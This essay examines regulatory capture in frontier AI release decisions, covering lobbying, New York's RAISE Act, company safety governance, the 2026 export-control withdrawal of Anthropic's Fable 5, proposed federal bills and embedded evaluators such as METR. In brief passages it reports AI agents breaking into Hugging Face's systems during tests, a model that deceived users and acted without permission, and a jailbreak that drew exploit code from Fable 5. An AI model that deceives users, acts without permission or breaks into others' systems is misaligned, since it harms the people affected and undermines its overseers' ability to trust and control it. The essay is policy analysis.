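The opposite charge is that AI companies and their investors are paying to prevent regulation. This attempt is easy to document because companies that lobby the US government must disclose what they spend. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, though much of that was spent on subjects other than AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

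Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws and says that a single national framework would protect jobs and innovation. Meta set up super PACs of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations are some evidence against the theory that OpenAI's leaders are united in wanting heavy regulation.

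Spending on this scale does not always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. Politicians may also have agreed with their donors before receiving any money, since donors tend to support politicians who already share their views.

New York's RAISE Act is a better case for the charge, because the texts from before and after the change can be compared. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it, and Leading the Future chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, as its first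 target. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

If the legislature's bill is the benchmark for the public interest, policy moved away from that benchmark and toward what the industry wanted, after the industry had worked for the change. It is less clear whether the industry caused it. Hochul said she was building on California's law, and President Trump had just signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws, so she had reasons to prefer a milder text regardless of what the companies did. Her office's drafts and its correspondence with the companies could show when she decided to drop the prohibition and who asked her to.

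## Who decides on the release of an AI model, and where capture can enter

Without a law like the prohibition Governor Hochul removed from New York's bill, a developer mostly decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release. A release passes through roughly six steps, and in most of them the evidence comes from employees of the company that wants to sell the model.

| Step | Who supplies the evidence | Who can say no | What an interested insider could change |
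|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The developer's researchers | Nobody yet, though a bad result can trigger later checks | How hard the testers try, and which version they test |
| Risk report | The same researchers and the safety staff | Its authors, by declining to sign | Which results go in, and how the report words them |
| Internal safety body | The authors of the report | Often nobody, because the body only advises | Who sits on it, and how long they get to read |
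| Chief executive and board | The safety body, and the sales staff | The chief executive, and at some companies a board committee | The launch date, by announcing it before the advice arrives |
| Outside assessors | The developer, by granting access | Nobody, though assessors may be able to publish | How much they see, and for how long |
| Government | The developer, its rivals and its customers | In practice, since June 2026, the US Commerce Department | The threshold, the timing, and whose complaint gets a hearing |

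### Tests and risk reports

A capability test sets a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and counts how often it succeeds. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model can complete the task more than half the time. A tester who allows one attempt reports 5%. A tester who allows 20 independent attempts reports a 64% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a criminal who kept trying would achieve. A researcher with shares in the company could report the first and avoid the extra safeguards without falsifying anything.

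The risk report draws a conclusion from such results. Some developers now write it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A safety case is easier to check than test scores alone because a critic can challenge one step at a time. But the company still writes it, and an author who wants the model released will pick the argument with the least evidence against it.

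This resembles delegated certification at Boeing, where employees checked each design against rules that the Federal Aviation Administration had written, except that AI developers mostly write the rules they check against.

### Who can overrule the people selling the model

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

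The twelve companies' policies did little to separate the people who assess risk from the people who decide. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose job was to oversee risk. Three other companies mentioned something similar, and the remaining eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and readers could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto.

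The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with strict reviewers and a vague policy would score poorly. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. But a company that matched the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, so the benchmark isn't impossibly strict.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep their policies vague. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. Promising to pause therefore carries more legal risk than saying the company "may consider" pausing, which is almost impossible to violate.

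Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement. Under the policy it followed in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. That officer, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder with a stake in the company, so splitting the decision did little to remove financial interest from it. Above them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board, but they do not approve releases. They could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but this would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

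There is also a revolving door between the trust and Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, and Anthropic has since announced that he will join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a ban on holding shares does not remove that incentive.

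At OpenAI, a board committee has a more direct power. It can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, which senior management can approve or reject, and the committee oversees those decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information many other times.

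Kolter's testimony is some of the best public evidence that a safety body at an AI company has done more than advise. It would be stronger if outsiders knew how long the delays lasted and whether management objected. OpenAI's charitable foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring, so a delay can cost the foundation money too. Its directors are still supposed to consider only its mission when they decide on safety.

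OpenAI changed its release process in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during tests of an unreleased model. The incident showed that a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, therefore describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. These are improvements, but the document says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so someone at the company chooses which ones the group sees.

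In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. An insider who wanted to release a model would want to loosen the rule at just that point. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards, and its pause in some training supports this. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had also divided the work of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, among other groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would bring safety closer to model development. Safety staff who work alongside developers learn of problems sooner, but they may also end up reporting to a manager with a launch date to meet, as Boeing's certifying engineers did after 2009.

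The clearest case of internal tests stopping a release came that autumn, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, which makes the case a weak test of a safety body's independence, because its job is hardest when customers would like a model that is dangerous to other people.

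Outside assessors can catch problems that insiders miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has promised four of them access to unreleased models and training data, and the evaluator METR has had access to internal data at Anthropic. This access does not give assessors the power to block a release.

### A licence that was not a licence

Until 2026 the American government's only regular part in release decisions was testing models that developers volunteered. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first. Officials then began to work out how to handle later models.

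President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, would decide which models were covered, using a secret test of their hacking ability. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

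A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying led to the cut to 30. If so, the industry got most of the cut it wanted. Whether the shorter period hurt the public depends on how much officials could have learned in the other 60 days, and on how badly hospitals and banks needed the model to find flaws in their own systems.

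Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for trusted partners. On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 that evening it had shut off both models for everyone.

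Accounts of the warning differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected. The letter also gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

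The legal basis was export control, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls this framework plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. In Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

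The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, saying that suitable safeguards were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. A letter seen by Reuters reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

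Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. There was no formal licensing requirement, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued with the government.

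### Who raised the alarm about Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the government on 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a different account, reported by Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.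 The difference matters because officials who asked for Amazon's opinion may already have been considering a ban.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a ban threatened that investment. *Investor and Informant*, by aicentral, reports that Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic and sells rival models through its cloud service. Amazon had been one of the first companies to receive Mythos, and it runs servers that are attractive targets for hackers. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models, which doesn't fit well with an attempt to damage one of them. Amazon had also reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. A commercial motive is possible, but no public evidence favors it over the simpler explanation that Amazon found a problem and reported it.

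Much less is known about the other callers. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. The calls were ordinary warnings if they came from banks worried about their computers, but if they came from rival AI developers, the government may have acted on the advice of firms that stood to gain Anthropic's customers. Publishing the names would help a great deal in distinguishing these cases, without telling an attacker anything about the jailbreak.

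Amazon's report may have prompted the controls without being the main reason for them. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

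### Safety, retaliation or a mistake

The technical evidence for the ban looks thin. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ask every day. Both judgements come from Anthropic or someone it chose to consult. But Anthropic names the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

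The administration also had reasons to dislike Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label, and Anthropic challenged this in court. After the June letter Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, which suggests the dispute was about more than a narrow technical problem.

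David Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not as dangerous as Mythos. The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is better evidence for its side, since OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and still had to wait 12 days. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning about the dangers of this class of model, so it is understandable that officials believed it.

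The most likely explanation is that officials who already distrusted Anthropic received an alarming report, understood it poorly and overreacted. A desire to retaliate may have made them more willing to act, but the quick reversal suggests that it was not their only motive. Neither explanation amounts to regulatory capture. But the episode shows that a few phone calls from companies can help get a competitor's product withdrawn within about a day, and a company with worse motives than Amazon's could use the same tactic.

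### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to act fast. If a model does help people break into power stations, every hour it stays on sale matters, and withdrawing it later will not erase what attackers have learned. Ordinary rule-making takes months, but the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, and does not publish them.

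Some secrecy is sensible too. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to criminals. Publishing the questions in a hacking test would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities American officials can detect.

These arguments cover the test questions and the jailbreak, but they do not explain why the public cannot know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. The administration has kept the whole framework private. It took comments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a draft, then briefed a small group of companies on the finished text on 4 August. An official conceded that the framework was not classified but told The Next Web that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which does not explain why it is private.

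Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a national-security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national-security risk. Officials from several offices conduct the review, so no single office is accountable for it. Outsiders do not know how the government will choose the trusted partners who get models early.

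Secrecy may even weaken security. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit and successor to the AI Safety Institute, to pause its public reports on models. Outsiders had been able to compare those reports with a company's own claims.

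The non-profit Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the complete framework on 7 August, in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), and by September it was pursuing its requests in court (Protect Democracy, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

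### What private bargaining makes possible

Suppose two developers submit models with identical test results, and officials clear the first after 10 days and the second after 30. If each model would earn $15 million a day, the extra 20 days would cost the second developer $300 million. Under published criteria, that developer could cite the rule and demand an explanation, and a journalist could compare the two cases. If the criteria were secret, nobody but the officials would know that the results were the same.

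In terms of the earlier bargaining model, secrecy raises R, the value of an official's favour, because an official who applies undefined terms has more freedom to help. It also lowers p, the chance that investigators catch an official who abuses that freedom.

The same freedom lets officials put pressure on a company. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work on shared priorities and a "significant compute allocation" for official testing and research. These are useful to a safety regulator, and Anthropic says that several continue work it was already doing. But a company losing millions of dollars a day would find it hard to refuse a less suitable request, such as dropping a lawsuit or accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. There is no evidence that officials asked for either, but nothing in the process would have revealed it if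 they had. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, adds that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested.

This kind of pressure is not regulatory capture, because the government is directing the firm. But the two can combine. A developer could ask a friendly official to make trouble for a competitor, and the official could do so by sending the competitor a letter about national security.

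None of this shows that anyone has captured the framework. Governments keep many honest decisions secret, and the known contents do not clearly favour one group. For example, the framework excludes open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people think this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, while others think it will hurt open developers by sending customers to models with the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Because it might help either side, it is poor evidence that one of them wrote it. The officials' drafts, their call logs and the time each model spent under review would be much better evidence, and the administration could release most of that without revealing how to hack anything.

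### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to replace this arrangement with a law, but none had passed. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Evidence | Power over a release | What might limit capture |
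|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Can block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations before release | An advanced model needs approval | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, and government evaluators inside the companies | Can block a model, and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws stay in force; the evaluators; developers' liability to third parties |

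The MONITOR Act and a power to block differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model stays off the market until an official approves it, so a developer seeking a favour needs an official to act. Under a power to block, the model is released unless an official stops it, so the developer only needs the official to delay. Inaction leaves less evidence than a signed approval, which makes the MONITOR Act better protected against corrosive capture. But the Act protects less against firms that want to keep competitors out, because an official could ruin a new company by not acting on its application. A deadline would help, provided that an official who misses it has to give reasons. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, delay would again be enough to release a dangerous model.

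The FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, which makes capture harder to detect. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture needs a benchmark, and without a fixed standard it is hard to show that a regulator has departed from one. The argument for flexibility is that any test of AI models written into law in 2026 would be out of date by 2027. Congress could address this by requiring the regulator to publish its standards and explain each change, while keeping the test questions secret.

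The SAFE AI Act would do the most to keep the government from depending on the company for information, because government evaluators would see a model as its developers do. Liability lets injured people challenge a bad release in court even if the regulator approved it. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and it had only one Republican backer. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices would also be at risk of cultural capture.

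Keeping stronger state laws is a useful safeguard because a company that had captured the federal regulator would still have to comply with California's laws. The large technology companies that lobbied in 2025 for a ban on enforcing state AI laws evidently saw those laws as a constraint.

All three proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter to Anthropic. Trahan told Nolan's readers that she wanted a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and Commerce is easier to question than the NSA. But Commerce also exists to promote American business, which would give the regulator the same conflict of interest that Japan's nuclear agency had before 2012. For its decisions to be more independent than those made in June 2026, the regulator would need a head with a fixed term, whom the secretary could not dismiss over an unwelcome decision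 about a model.

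## Inspectors who work inside the firm

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as American regulators have placed inspectors inside banks and nuclear power stations for decades. An inspector who visits once a year mostly sees what the firm has prepared for the visit. One who comes in every day can hear about a failed test while the engineers are still arguing over it, and can ask for a report before a manager has edited it. But a resident inspector also depends on the firm's staff to explain things, and has to keep working with them after writing harsh findings.

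Research on banks suggests that it helps to have examiners nearby. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, examines what American banks did after their regulator closed the field office that had supervised them. Compared with similar banks, they paid out more cash, borrowed more heavily and became more likely to fail. The examiners had worked near these banks rather than inside them, so the study doesn't test the effect of placing inspectors within a firm. But it is evidence against the simple view that local inspectors are too friendly with banks to do any good.

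Inspectors who work inside a firm can still miss a problem if none of them examines the office where it arises. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked at the bank, but none in that office.

### The New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of Wall Street's largest banks. After the 2008 crash, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crash. Beim interviewed Fed staff and delivered a confidential report in 2009. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim also found that examiners hesitated to contradict their superiors and sought so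 much agreement before acting that warnings were weakened before they reached senior staff.

Beim's interviewees knew how the crisis had turned out, so hindsight may have affected their memories. But they were describing their own workplace, and admitting to deference was unlikely to make them look good.

The New York Fed then recruited more specialists from outside. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined in October 2011 and worked as an inspector inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in September 2014.

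In one recording, examiners had just questioned Goldman about a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander appear better capitalised. Michael Silva, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman, had privately called the deal "legal but shady". One examiner worried that the team's questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The worry makes some sense because, although Fed examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, they can ask for a record only after learning that it exists.

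Segarra had also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Silva pressed her to soften this conclusion, and in May 2012 the Fed fired her, seven months after she started. In response to the broadcast, the New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and bases personnel decisions on performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether her account was right.

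The dispute over the policy is weaker evidence of capture than the conversation about Santander. Goldman had written some rules on conflicts, so a reasonable supervisor could have thought that "no policy" overstated the problem. In the Santander conversation, the examiners were talking among themselves, and no one from the bank was there to placate. No one had to offer them anything, which fits James Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

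### Two examiners for the same bank

A few recordings from one bank cannot establish how much an examiner's closeness to a bank affects the result. A better method is to send different examiners to the same firm and compare their verdicts. American law requires many banks to be inspected by different examiners.

A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The two typically take turns examining it on a schedule set in advance. Each scores the bank from 1 (soundest) to 5, based on factors such as its capital, loan quality and management. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation as a natural experiment.

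The fixed schedule makes the comparison fair because neither banks nor supervisors can choose who examines which bank. Otherwise, weak banks might pick lenient examiners, or supervisors might send their strictest people to the weakest banks. The two supervisors examine the same bank in turn, so a consistent difference in scores probably comes from the examiners.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often when their turn came. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners, which suggests that stricter supervision changed what banks did or admitted as well as their ratings. Bank failure rates were higher in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which makes it harder to argue that federal examiners were just needlessly strict.

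The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An examiner who knows that the town's largest employer borrows from a bank may hesitate to downgrade that bank out of sincere concern for the town. Neither group of examiners was based inside the banks, so the study does not measure the effect of working there. It shows that agencies can differ greatly in strictness toward the same firm, and that a fixed rotation between them reveals the difference.

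### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing resident inspectors at power stations in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It normally assigns at least two to each site. Federal rules require the plant's operator to give them rent-free offices and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. The operator must also ensure that its staff do not tell others that an inspector has arrived.

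Inspectors generally have to move to another site after seven years, a limit that used to be five. A shorter posting gives friendships less time to develop, but it also wastes more expertise. If an inspector needs a year to learn a plant, that is a seventh of a seven-year posting but half of a two-year one. Having two inspectors helps because the commission can replace them at different times and always keep someone who knows the plant. Frequent moves also disrupt inspectors' families, which makes it harder to recruit good people.

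Resident inspectors can still miss serious damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid over a period of years while inspectors were on site. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002. The inspectors had the access to look for the corrosion, but they also needed enough time and suspicion to pursue signs that the operator had explained away.

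### METR moves into Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced the first such team, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see it and publish their reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself.

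Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

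The French technology site Clubic describes more of the terms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this, after internal approval. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

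That last rule protects trade secrets, but it also isolates the team. An evaluator who is unsure whether a result is alarming would normally ask a colleague, but most of the people the six can discuss it with in detail work for Anthropic.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but they see less. Bottom-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting in the bottom tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access. A trial period is a reasonable way to learn whether an organisation can keep secrets, but it also gives a newcomer a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which decides whether it gets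 more access.

In September Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. METR may have obtained its terms because it is well known and Anthropic needed a credible evaluator. A newer organisation would have less bargaining power.

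METR is freer than a bank examiner to publish what it finds, since American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks secret. But unlike a bank supervisor, it cannot order changes.

### The November assessment

METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

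The study began before the embedded team's arrangement and was separate from it, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Its redaction terms were looser and let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The study is therefore a useful test of what an evaluator can achieve with deep access, but not quite of the October agreement.

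According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and involved around fifteen interviews and a study of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

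Much of the estimate depends on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

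Unreleased models made a large difference to the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, which an outsider with access only to public models would have missed. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between that estimate and the doubling in measured progress is a good reason for evaluators not to rely on what employees tell them informally.

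Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, and it listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, so outsiders cannot check one of the most important parts of any forecast.

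McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because a technique that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the secrecy protected its lead. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction had only a commercial justification.

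The narrower October terms might not have changed much. Anthropic's announcement gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a study of how quickly a company improves its models is mostly about those two things.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration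 overall.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial by itself, but it matters because a company's safety policy can attach duties to a threshold, and a confident statement that the figure is below it discourages further questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

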